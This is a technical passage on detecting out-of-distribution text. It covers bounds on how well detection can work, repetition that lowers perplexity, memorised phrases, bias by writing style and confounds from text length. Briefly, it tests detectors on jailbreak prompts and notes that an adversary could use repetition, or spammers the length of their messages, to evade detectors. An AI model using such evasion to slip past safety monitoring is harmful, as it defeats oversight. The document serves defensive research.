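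Sadasivan and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from their bound. They assume that the distance δ between human and model text shrinks as language models get better at imitating people, which would eventually make detection impossible. That assumption is hard to test because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so no sample can cover them. They therefore sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Estimated this way, the distance between web text and GPT-2's output was smaller for larger GPT-2 models. But merging tokens can only hide differences between distributions, so the true distances may be much larger than these estimates.

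### What the counterfactual reviews leave open

For the edited film reviews, the oracle's score of 77.5% implies only that δ is at least 0.33. The true distance could be anywhere between that and 1. A high score proves that two distributions are far apart, but a low score doesn't prove that they are close, because the detector may just be poor.

An oracle of this kind doesn't set an upper limit on detection performance either. On the held-out news categories, confidence scored 78.9% and the oracle scored 72.0%. The higher score raises the minimum distance for that pair from 0.25 to 0.35, and a better detector might raise it further.

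Word counts may miss some of what changed in the edited reviews. Suppose a collection has 100 reviews of romances, 80 of them positive, and 100 of horror films, 20 of them positive. After the editors reverse the sentiment of every review, 20 of the romance reviews and 80 of the horror reviews are positive. The collection still has 100 reviews of each genre and 100 of each sentiment, so words about genre and sentiment are about as common as before. Only the combinations of genre and sentiment have changed, and a logistic regression on word counts can't use combinations. However, a sentiment classifier that had learned to associate romance with praise would make many mistakes. Kaushik and colleagues found this kind of association in the original reviews, and it disappeared when they added the edited ones to the training data.

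Differences in review length could also have made detection look easier than it is. Kaushik and colleagues removed the longest 20% of reviews before choosing which to edit. If the ID set still included reviews of every length, about a fifth of it was longer than nearly all the edited reviews. A detector could then reach an AUROC of about 60% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) from length alone. For perplexity, another bias makes detection look harder. The edited reviews are based on IMDB's training split, and Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on the training split of each ID dataset. The model had therefore probably seen most of the text in each edited review, which would make the review look more normal.

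Sampling error matters less. With 2,440 edited reviews, perplexity's AUROC of 53.5% has a standard error of less than one point, so the score is probably above chance. Perplexity is still useless for flagging single reviews, since a threshold that catches 95% of the edited ones also flags 93.1% of the ordinary ones. Even the oracle would flag 69.3%. The oracle's AUROC is less certain because its test used only a fifth of the data, or about 488 edited reviews. Its standard error is roughly 1.5 points, so the minimum for δ could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.38. These results don't show whether edited and ordinary reviews largely overlap or whether a better detector could tell them apart.

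### One text or a whole stream

The 59.5% limit at δ = 0.1 applies to decisions about single texts. An operator may instead want to know whether the stream of incoming texts as a whole has changed, which can be much easier to determine.

Suppose that a detector's scores follow a bell curve for both ID and OOD texts, with the same spread, and that the OOD curve is d standard deviations higher. Then

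AUROC = Φ( d / √2 )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 0.1, the AUROC for one text is 52.8%. Averaging the scores of 400 independent texts divides the random variation by 20 and leaves the shift as it was, so d becomes 2. The AUROC for telling a batch of 400 OOD texts from a batch of 400 ID texts is then about 92%.

By the same reasoning, perplexity could be useful for some of the challenge sets. An AUROC of 44.5% for Negation corresponds to a fall in the score of about 0.2 standard deviations. When scores are averaged over 400 pairs, the same fall is about 4 standard deviations of the average, which a test for changes in either direction would easily detect. The counterfactual reviews raise the score by about 0.12 standard deviations, enough for an AUROC of 96% with batches of 400.

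*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, shows that however close two different distributions are, the total variation distance between batches of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. According to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a quantity called the Chernoff information sets the rate. For two bell curves 0.1 standard deviations apart, it is 0.00125 per text, so in the long run every 800 additional texts shrink the remaining overlap by a factor of about 2.7. The best possible detector compares the batch's probabilities under the two distributions, so building it requires knowing both.

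Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable. Sentences in one document depend on each other, and a teacher can't ask a student for several essays just to check who wrote them. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the scores of every two texts in a batch lowers the AUROC for batches of 400 from 92% to 74%, and no batch size can raise it above 76%. Such a correlation could easily arise if, for example, the day's news affects all of that day's texts.

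A shift is harder to detect when only some of the texts in a batch come from the new distribution. If a tenth of them do, the average score moves by 0.01 standard deviations instead of 0.1. Batches of 400 then give an AUROC of 56%, and getting back to 92% takes batches of 40,000.

A two-sample test checks whether a reference sample and a new one could have come from the same distribution. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how many images such tests need in practice, using pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The method that worked best fed the images through an ordinary classifier and compared its output probabilities across the two samples, one class at a time. They set the significance level at 5%, so when nothing has changed, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The table gives the share of changes that this method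 detected, with "small" and "large" referring to the strength of the change, such as the amount of noise.

| Strength of the change | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The method often missed small changes, even with 10,000 images. It also often missed changes that affected only a tenth of the images, detecting 25% of these changes with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit such cases better. They also point out that a test on a classifier's outputs can miss a change entirely, because many different inputs produce the same output. A larger batch does not help if the change leaves the outputs exactly as they were.

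Rabanser and colleagues state that their method can't decide whether any single sample is ID or OOD, even when it detects a shift. A detected shift may also be harmless. Their tests found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The difference was statistically significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) but didn't harm the classifier. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they had to get correct labels for the most unusual new images and check the classifier's answers against them.

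### What the impossibility theorems assume

So far, the ID and OOD distributions have been a fixed pair. But a detector's designer usually knows only the ID distribution and wants to detect whatever OOD data may arrive. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024, extending a 2022 conference paper), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when this is possible. They call detection learnable for a family of ID and OOD pairs if some algorithm, trained only on ID data, approaches the best result its type of model can achieve as the training data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every pair in the family, at a rate that doesn't depend on the pair.

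If the family contains all possible pairs, detection isn't learnable for any model that can give different answers to different inputs. One cause is overlap, where the same text could be either ID or OOD. The best decision for such a text depends on how common OOD texts are, and a sample of ID texts contains no information about that.

Removing the overlap doesn't solve the problem. A new text that differs from everything in the training sample may be OOD, or it may be a normal text that the sample happened to miss, and the training data could look the same in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for the family of all non-overlapping pairs, although the result requires two further conditions when AUROC is the measure. The model must be flexible enough to rank any given input as the most anomalous, and its capacity must be small compared with the number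 of possible inputs. Capacity here means the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a model can sort into two groups in every possible way.

Language models appear to meet the capacity condition easily. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴¹ texts of 30 tokens, far more than the theorem requires for any real network. A related theorem about error rate instead of AUROC requires infinitely many possible inputs, so it doesn't strictly apply to texts of limited length.

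These theorems don't rule out a detector that works for a particular pair or a restricted family. For example, searching for "and false is not true" detects the Negation set almost perfectly, but only someone who expected that phrase would search for it. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, including one for the case where there are finitely many possible ID distributions and, for each one, a single decision rule works well for every OOD distribution that may accompany it. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different situations need different detectors.

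Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed may depend on the distribution, with no common limit. Even then, detection isn't learnable for all non-overlapping pairs of ID and OOD distributions. It becomes learnable if a gap of some known size separates every ID text from every OOD text, or if the probability density of either distribution can't change too abruptly. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have properties like these.

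With a known gap, their algorithm can accept every input that lies closer than the gap to some training example and flag the rest. This is hard to apply to text because some of the shifts in this section are very small edits. If distance is the number of words added, removed or replaced, the Negation pairs are at most five words from normal pairs, so the gap must be smaller than that. The algorithm would then flag any new text that differs from every training text by five words or more. That would include nearly every longer normal sentence unless the training sample were impossibly large.

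## Repetition within a text

On most of the challenge sets above, perplexity scored a few points below 50%. Repetitive text causes much larger errors in the same direction, because each copy of a phrase makes the next copy more probable to the model.

In an example with invented surprisals, a text of twenty tokens averages 3.5 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of 33. The writer then adds the same four-token phrase five times. The phrase doesn't suit the text, so the first copy averages 5.0 nats per token, but the later copies average only 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

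| Copies of the phrase | Latest copy (nats per token) | Average over the whole text (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.50 | 33.1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.75 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.43 | 30.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.06 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.74 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.48 | 11.9 |

One copy correctly makes the text look more unusual. A second copy lowers perplexity below its starting value, and five copies cut it to about a third. Further copies at 0.1 nats per token would push it towards 1.1, close to the minimum of 1 for a perfectly predictable text.

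Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, ran a similar test on real text. They scored 2,786 Wikipedia passages with a large version of GPT-2, then repeated the end of each passage and scored it again. Repeating the final token once raised perplexity in 70% of passages, perhaps because that token is often a full stop and double full stops are rare. Repeating the last ten tokens once raised it in only 2.4% of passages, and repeating them three times raised it in none. Some of the drop in perplexity may come from the added length, since longer passages tended to have lower perplexity anyway.

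### How a model copies

When a phrase repeats in a text, the earlier tokens already include its continuation, so a model that can find it there can predict the next tokens with little uncertainty.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two of these heads can work together to copy a continuation from earlier in the text. For example, a news story might mention "Deborah Pryce" once and later reach a second "Deborah". In an early layer, the first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Pryce" is marked as following "Deborah". In a later layer, the second head, known as an induction head, looks for a record that matches the current token, finds it at "Pryce", and raises the probability that "Pryce"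 comes next. The process doesn't depend on meaning, and the standard test for an induction head uses a repeated sequence of random tokens.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, with scores from 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. But disabling the feed-forward block in the same layer harmed copying at least about as much as disabling the head. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism gets more complex in larger models, but the principle stays the same.

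In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) measured how much an earlier copy of a list helps a model predict the list when it appears again. They gave the small version of GPT-2 short stories in which a character writes down ten nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. When the second list was identical to the first, its surprisal was 2% of the first list's. The figure was 58% when the same nouns came in a different order and 96% when the nouns were new. Lengthening the story between the two lists, up to 435 tokens, made little difference.

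The ability comes from training. The same kind of network with random weights showed no drop in surprisal, and one trained only on a set of Wikipedia articles showed a small drop, to 88% for an identical list.

### Each copy strengthens the next

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a language model sentences repeated up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. When a sentence had appeared once before, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than at their first occurrence. The probabilities kept rising with further repetition until they levelled off, and they rose fastest for sentences that were fairly probable to begin with. They named this rise in probability the self-reinforcement effect.

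In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1 in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. Its surprisal therefore fell from 3.5 nats to nearly 0. Ten copies of a sentence greatly raised its probability in every model tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters, even when the sentence consisted of random tokens.

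The copies need not be exact either. When Yan and colleagues kept only two neighbouring tokens fixed and replaced the others at random in each repetition, the probability of the second token rose from about 0 to 0.4. It rose to about 0.2 when other tokens separated the two. Reinforcement was stronger in larger models, so giving a detector a larger language model is unlikely to help.

Yan and colleagues trace the effect to ordinary text. They counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. Names and technical terms follow this pattern, so a model that learns to copy makes better predictions.

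Whole sentences rarely recur in this way. In the Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues used, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before. Even a model that estimated this probability perfectly would give a repeated sentence low perplexity. An event with a probability of 0.02% has a surprisal of 8.5 nats, or 0.43 nats per token for a sentence of twenty tokens. A new sentence of the same length at 3.5 nats per token has a surprisal of 70 nats, so any particular new sentence is far less likely than an exact copy of the previous one. Better probability estimates would therefore not remove the problem.

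Induction heads are also only part of the explanation. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) produced the same repeated text in two ways with Pythia, a family of open models. In the first, they gave the model the opening of an ordinary sentence and always took its most probable next token, which led to a loop for 82% of 16,000 sentences. In the second, they gave the model the looping phrase twice and let it continue.

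The model produced the same output in both conditions but with different probabilities. After ordinary text, it gave the loop a high probability from the first round. After the two presented copies, the probability started low and rose quickly. Two attention heads contributed in both conditions. A third, in layer 8, promoted the loop after ordinary text but suppressed it after the presented copies, and one in layer 10 was active only after the presented copies.

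A detector that reads text from outside the model is closer to the second condition, where the first copy of a phrase can still look unusual. A detector that scores a model's own output, as Ren and colleagues did with summaries, may face the first condition, where perplexity gives no early warning. Turning off the attention heads that copy presented phrases would probably not fix both conditions.

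### Measurements on newer models

Newer language models also assign low perplexity to repetitive nonsense. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models in conversations of up to an hour and scored transcripts with other language models. Llama 3.1 8B gave four readable excerpts perplexities of 30 to 48 and four gibberish excerpts perplexities of 3 to 4. Mistral-7B gave the readable excerpts 19 to 42 and the gibberish 3 to 5. One gibberish excerpt began "of many of of of of a of four of of all".

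Kim and colleagues chose these eight excerpts to illustrate the problem. Across all 2,750 one-minute stretches of speech, the perplexities of gibberish and readable speech overlapped, so no single threshold could separate them.

Han-yu Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found a limit to the effect. Wang repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability at two places. Directly after the block of copies, the probability rose and levelled off, as in the older studies. In a new sentence after the block, it rose for the first few copies and then fell. The rise and fall occurred in all 13 models tested, and in Qwen2.5-14B the average probability fell from 0.22 after three copies to 0.07 after thirty. Repetition therefore makes the repeated block predictable, but not necessarily the same word elsewhere. The block usually affects perplexity more because it contains most of the copies.

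Current models still produce repetitive loops. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B did so in 2 of 10 samples on a long task in Chinese.

### Three reversed scores and an exception

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, perplexity had an AUROC far below 50% on three of the challenge sets. The in-distribution data were ordinary MNLI pairs in each case. Naik and colleagues built these three sets automatically. HANS, another of the challenge sets, comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019).

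| OOD set | First sentence | Second sentence | Perplexity AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "I love the Cinderella story." | "I hate the Cinderella story." | 4.5 |
| Length Mismatch | An MNLI premise with "and true is true" added five times | The original hypothesis | 19.6 |
| Numerical Reasoning | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" | The same sentence with "less than 750" instead of "350" | 27.5 |
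| HANS | "The doctor was paid by the actor." | "The doctor paid the actor." | 98.3 |

Arora and colleagues attribute all three reversals to repetition, either of the added phrase or of the premise in the hypothesis.

For Length Mismatch, a comparison with the Word Overlap set supports this. AUROC was 42.4% with one copy of "and true is true" and 19.6% with five. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, these figures correspond to falls in the mean score of 0.27 and 1.2 standard deviations. However, even if earlier copies didn't help the model predict later ones, twenty easily predicted tokens would lower a text's average more than four would.

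The explanation is incomplete for the other two sets because HANS has just as much overlap. McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to catch classifiers that assume a premise implies any sentence made from its words. If overlap were enough to lower perplexity, HANS should also score far below 50%.

One difference is how closely the second sentence copies the first. An Antonym pair changes a single word. In a third of HANS, the second sentence reorders the words or leaves some out from the middle. In the rest, it is an unbroken piece of the first sentence, but often a short one, such as "The actor danced." The experiment with lists of nouns suggests that this difference matters, since 58% of the surprisal remained when the nouns were reordered and only 2% when they were copied exactly. Arora and colleagues used GPT-2 of the same size, fine-tuned on MNLI.

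The first sentences of Antonym and HANS pairs also differ. In an Antonym pair, the first sentence comes from MNLI itself, so the language model assigns it an ordinary likelihood. In a HANS pair, it comes from a template filled from a small vocabulary of people and actions, which produces sentences such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker." HANS sentences are also short, so a large share of their tokens come near the start, where the model has little context for predicting them.

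More invented numbers show how these differences could combine:

| Pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 12 tokens at 3.5 nats | 8 tokens at 3.0 nats | 27 |
| Antonym | 12 tokens at 3.5 nats | 11 tokens at 0.5 nats, 1 at 6.0 | 9 |
| HANS | 8 tokens at 5.5 nats | 5 tokens at 3.0 nats | 94 |

Even if the model copied the second HANS sentence at a loss of only 0.5 nats per token, the pair would have a perplexity of 36, compared with 27 for the ordinary pair. If instead the first HANS sentence had a loss of only 3.5 nats per token, the two pairs would have the same perplexity. With these numbers, the odd first sentence determines whether the HANS pair has the higher perplexity, while the inexact copying only weakens the reduction in perplexity from repetition.

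Numerical Reasoning fits this account. Its first sentences come from algebra problems, which are unlike MNLI, and its reversal is milder than Antonym's. But the published scores are for whole pairs, and separate averages for first and second sentences would test the account directly.

HANS is extremely repetitive as a collection, with 1,000 examples from each template. This repetition doesn't lower its perplexity, because the model scores each pair separately and has no earlier example to copy from. Phrases that are common across a training corpus can lower perplexity even if the text being scored doesn't repeat them, but the HANS templates were not in the training set.

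### Reversing the score or flagging both tails

Arora and colleagues note that an adversary could use repetition to mislead a detector based on a language model. Even without an adversary, a detector that ranks repetitive text as the most normal needs some correction.

Reversing the score raises the AUROC for Antonym from 4.5% to 95.5% but lowers it for HANS from 98.3% to 1.7%. It also ruins the detection of new sources, where perplexity did best. On SST-2 to Yelp, for example, the AUROC falls from 98.7% to 1.3%. The operator would need OOD examples to decide whether to reverse the score.

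The detector could instead flag perplexities that are unusually high or unusually low. This needs no OOD examples, since both thresholds are set using ID text. However, the allowed false alarms must be split between the two thresholds, so each must be stricter than a single threshold would be. The table estimates the share of each set caught when 5% of ID texts are wrongly flagged, assuming that the logarithm of perplexity is normally distributed with equal spread in each set. These estimates are calculated from the published AUROCs, not measured directly.

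| OOD set | High perplexity only | Low perplexity only | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 91% | under 1% | 85% |
| Antonym | under 1% | 77% | 67% |
| Length Mismatch | under 1% | 33% | 23% |
| Numerical Reasoning | under 1% | 21% | 14% |

Flagging both tails loses 6 points on HANS and gains 67 on Antonym, which seems worthwhile. It still misses most of Length Mismatch and Numerical Reasoning. It also fails when an odd passage raises perplexity and a repetitive one lowers it by about as much. In the first example of this section, two copies of an unsuitable phrase left perplexity at 31, close to the original 33. The low tail can also include harmless text, such as a standard legal notice.

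### Measuring repetition directly

A separate feature can measure repetition without a language model. Kim and colleagues use the share of four-word sequences that are repeats:

repetition = 1 − (distinct four-word sequences) / (all four-word sequences)

They treat a stretch of 32 spoken words as repetitive if the result is at least 0.30. A ten-word premise with "and true is true" added five times has 27 four-word sequences, 14 of them distinct, so it scores 0.48 and is easily caught. The pair about Tim's cement scores 0.28, just under the threshold. The Cinderella pair, from the set where perplexity does worst, is also missed. It scores 0 because the changed word interrupts every four-word sequence the two sentences might have shared. Counting two-word sequences would raise its score to 0.22, but ordinary writing also repeats many pairs of words.

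The "of many of of" excerpt scores 0 as well. A measure of vocabulary would help here. *RangeSWA* (2026) evaluates machine-written text using perplexity together with four-word repetition and the entropy of the word counts, which is low when a few words dominate. It marks some results with an entropy below 5 as lacking diversity. That cutoff doesn't work for short texts, since a 20-word text has an entropy of at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. A detector would need a different threshold for each length.

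All such features also flag legitimate repetition. Tanaka-Ishii's *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) reports repeated strings of up to nearly 60 characters in a novel of about 590,000 characters. Chatbot users may even have a reason to repeat themselves. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that giving a model the same prompt twice raised accuracy, in one case from 21% to 97% on a specially built task. A detector would flag these harmless prompts if the reference sample contained few like them.

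A compression program offers a more general measure of repetition, because it stores a repeated string as a short reference to the earlier copy. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used one called zlib in a search for passages that GPT-2 had memorised. Many candidates with low perplexity were loops, such as "I love you" repeated many times. Dividing perplexity by the compressed size helped separate these from memorised passages, since loops compress to a very small size. An OOD detector could use the same comparison to find text that is predictable only because it repeats itself.

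Combining perplexity with compression may help little where repetitive loops aren't the main source of error. In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023), combining perplexity with zlib improved the choice among candidate continuations only marginally. Compression also depends on long matches, so it will remove little from a short pair of sentences.

### Changing the language model

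The remaining option is to make the model less likely to copy. Xu and colleagues further trained a model on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that is smallest when each token's probability is a fixed fraction λ of its probability in the previous copy. If λ were 0.5 and the training worked perfectly, the loss per token would rise by 0.69 nats with each new copy, so perplexity would increase with repetition. In their experiments, the method reduced loops without raising perplexity on ordinary text.

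They developed the method to improve generated text, though, and did not test it for OOD detection. Its training examples repeat whole sentences exactly, so it may not help much with near-copies like those in Antonym.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, found that people and GPT-2 made similar predictions the first time they saw a passage, but different ones when it was repeated. They traced the difference to particular attention heads in a middle layer, and making those heads favour recent tokens brought the model's predictions much closer to people's. In a detector, weaker copying would leave more surprisal in repeated text. It would also raise the surprisal of names and technical terms in long normal documents, where copying keeps it low.

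## Stock phrases, memorised passages and text length

A phrase that appears only once in a text can still be highly predictable if it was common in the model's training data. The remedies for repetition don't help here, because neither compressing the text nor counting repeated word sequences reveals anything unusual. Text length also distorts likelihood scores, and scoring a model's output instead of its input creates further problems. The model's probabilities are sometimes wrong, but more often they are right and measure something other than what the detector needs.

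### Phrases from the training data

Suppose a 200-token software licence occurs ten times in a training corpus of a trillion tokens. The probability that it starts at a random point in the corpus is ten in a trillion, so the whole licence has a surprisal of about 25 nats, or 0.13 nats per token (a perplexity of 1.1). A newly written passage of the same length, at 3.5 nats per token, has a surprisal of 700 nats. Even a perfect model of the corpus would score the licence as extremely normal, because its first few tokens identify it and the rest follows almost with certainty.

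A real model can only reach such a low perplexity if it has memorised the passage. Memorised text can hide an unusual request in the same message. If 170 tokens of licence text at 0.1 nats each precede a strange request of 30 tokens at 6 nats each, the message averages just under 1 nat per token and has a perplexity of 2.7. An ordinary message at 3.5 nats per token has a perplexity of 33, so the message containing the strange request looks far more normal.

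Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether perplexity really follows the frequency of phrases in the training data. They used OLMo, a language model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. For each statement in a set of true and false claims, they looked up how often every sequence of six tokens occurs in Dolma and took the logarithm of the average count:

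score(s) = log( (1/m) · Σᵢ c(gᵢ) )

Here g₁ to gₘ are the six-token sequences in the statement, and c(gᵢ) is the number of times gᵢ occurs in the corpus. They also altered the whole set in different ways, for example by adding typos, translating the statements into French or Spanish, or changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*. Across twelve versions, average perplexity and the frequency score had a correlation of −0.69, so versions with more common phrases tended to have lower perplexity.

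This is moderate evidence. Each of the twelve points is an average over a whole version of the dataset, so the correlation may be different for single sentences. With so few points, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to −0.9, even assuming the versions are independent. The frequency score is also sensitive to single stock phrases. A statement with one sequence that occurs a million times and nine that never occur averages 100,000, while a statement with ten sequences that each occur 1,000 times averages only 1,000.

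Perplexity also depended more on wording than on meaning. Negating the statements reversed which ones were true but left their average perplexity unchanged. Haller and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal vectors. The classifiers usually did worse on versions with less familiar wording, as measured by higher perplexity, although performance declined little for the Gemma 3 models on several datasets.

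Ren and colleagues trained a model to translate English news and other text into French, then tested it on several unfamiliar domains, including legal text. Of the distinct words in the legal test set, 48.8% also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out text from the training distribution. None of their nine scores detected the legal text, with AUROCs from 35.5% to 51.1%. However, it was among the test sets the model translated best, so the failure to detect it probably did little harm.

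In cases like the licence, the model's probability is roughly correct for its training corpus, but the detector is meant to flag text that is unusual for a particular deployment. A software licence is common on the web but would be very odd in a restaurant review. Fine-tuning the model on reference texts should narrow this gap, but it may not remove what the model memorised earlier.

Rare names cause the opposite problem. If a surname has a probability of one in ten million, its surprisal is 16.1 nats, compared with 6.9 nats for one with a probability of one in a thousand. Replacing the common name with the rare one in a 20-token sentence raises perplexity by 58%. The rare name really is improbable, but a bank customer with that name may have written an ordinary letter.

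### Formal and informal writers

Writing style has a similar effect, and detectors of AI-written text provide the clearest measurements. These detectors often treat *low* perplexity as a sign of AI, because language models tend to write predictably. According to *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026), between 74% and 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 has lower perplexity than the median text of similar length by a professional writer.

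Such detectors are therefore biased against people who write fluent, formal prose. Smirnov compared formal and informal human texts and found that surprisal under a reference model ranked the formal one as more machine-like 67.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased score. A score based on the rank of each word among the model's predictions did so 90.7% of the time.

The bias arises because predictability is only half of the evidence. The best test of whether an AI wrote a text x uses a ratio:

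Λ(x) = p(x | AI) / p(x | human)

A perplexity score approximates how probable a text is as AI output but ignores how probable it is as human writing. If a formal essay is a thousand times more probable than an informal one both as AI output and as human writing, the two essays provide equal evidence of AI authorship. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two scores that correct for how predictable a text should be, did not show the bias against formal writers (45.4% and 32.8%).

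An OOD detector flags texts with high perplexity, so the same difference makes it flag informal writers more often. Suppose that half of a system's normal users write formally and half informally, and that their scores follow bell curves with equal spread and an AUROC of 67.5% between them. A threshold that flags 5% of all these users' texts would flag about 2% of the formal ones and 8% of the informal ones. Informal writing is less predictable, but treating it as out-of-distribution is a mistake when half the texts in the reference distribution are informal.

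Evidence is mixed on which writers AI-text detectors wrongly flag most often. Smirnov notes that earlier audits repeatedly found more false alarms for people writing in English as a second language. By contrast, when Smirnov's own trained detector was set to catch 90% of AI text, it wrongly flagged 8.0% of formal essays by native speakers, 0.5% of explanations from Reddit, and about 0.1% of essays by non-native speakers. False alarm rates can depend heavily on the threshold. For Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, the rate was near zero at this setting but 46.5% at the default one.

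These last figures are weaker evidence about perplexity than the comparison of scores, because the trained detector uses its own internal measure of how typical a text is. The correlation between its scores and GPT-2's surprisal was no longer significant among texts of equal length.

### Why averages are noisy for short texts

Total probability falls with every token, which is why perplexity uses an average. For example, a review of 230 tokens at 3.5 nats each has a total surprisal of 805 nats. A strange sentence of 10 tokens at 5 nats each has only 50, so it looks much more normal by total probability. In an appendix to *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, total probability had an AUROC close to 0% with long IMDB reviews as ID and short SST-2 sentences as OOD, while perplexity reached 96.9%.

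Averages create a different problem, because they vary more when a text is short. Suppose that the tokens of normal texts have a mean surprisal of 3.5 nats with a standard deviation of 3 nats, and that those of OOD texts have a mean of 4.5 nats with the same spread. If the tokens are independent, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of 3/√n. With a threshold of 4.0 nats, and treating the averages as normally distributed, the results are:

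| Tokens in the text | Standard deviation of the average (nats) | Normal texts wrongly flagged | OOD texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 30% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 4.8% | 95% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.04% | over 99.9% |

If half of the normal texts have 10 tokens and half have 100, the short ones cause 86% of the false alarms. In real text, neighbouring tokens are not independent, so averages converge more slowly than the table suggests. Short texts, like the HANS sentences, also tend to have a higher average surprisal because they give the model little context.

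Neither problem is a model error, because long texts are less probable than short ones and a few tokens give less evidence than many. The mistake is to compare texts of different lengths against one threshold. An operator with enough normal texts could set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. This would make the false alarm rate similar across lengths, but short OOD texts would remain hard to catch.

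### Matching texts for length

Length can also make a detector look better than it is. If spam messages are mostly longer than ordinary ones, any score that rises with length will separate the two groups, regardless of content. Saghir tested for this by comparing messages of similar length. The method sorts all texts into ten groups by token count, drops any group that contains only normal or only anomalous texts, and draws equal numbers of each kind from every remaining group.

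The table shows results for four scores on ordinary and spam text messages, and on ordinary prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. All four use the internal vectors of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of its probabilities.

| Score | Spam, all texts (AUROC, %) | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all texts | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
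| Input-D²H | 91.9 | 53.0 | 83.6 | 45.5 |
| CED-1C | 89.0 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 62.6 |
| Input-TV | 52.8 | 80.5 | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| Trajectory radius | 82.8 | 84.8 | 76.5 | 85.0 |

Input-D²H combines a measure of how widely a text's token vectors spread around their average with a measure of how far an average of the most important ones moves between layers. It detected spam best before text lengths were matched, but performed almost at chance afterwards. Both measures can depend on length, since an average over few tokens is less stable. Input-TV measures how unevenly a text's distance from the reference changes between layers. Its score on spam rose by almost 28 points after lengths were matched, apparently because differences in length had hidden most of its ability to separate the two groups.

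Matching messages by length changes which ones are in the test, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same spam messages were shorter or longer. For the trajectory radius, a distance based on nine features of how the vectors change across layers, only 118 spam and ordinary messages remained, about 30% of the usable ones. These may be unusual messages, such as the shortest spam and the longest ordinary texts. If about as many remained for Input-D²H, its matched AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 5 points. Input-D²H might therefore still detect spam weakly, but its 39-point fall is much too large to be chance.

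The AUROC of 91.9% may still be correct. If the spam an operator receives is longer than the other messages, length is a genuine clue that will help the detector. However, the result doesn't show that the detector recognises unusual content, and spammers could evade the detector by changing the length of their messages.

Length differences don't explain every high score. In tests by Arora and colleagues, perplexity separated IMDB reviews from the much shorter SST-2 sentences about equally well with either set as ID. If perplexity were simply higher for short texts, it would help detection when SST-2 was OOD but hurt it when IMDB was.

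### When a model is sure of a bad summary

The perplexity of a model's output raises a different problem. Ren and colleagues tried this score first for their summariser because it resembles a classifier's confidence score, with each token treated as a choice among classes. Hofmann and colleagues later repeated the test on the same kind of summariser and also measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

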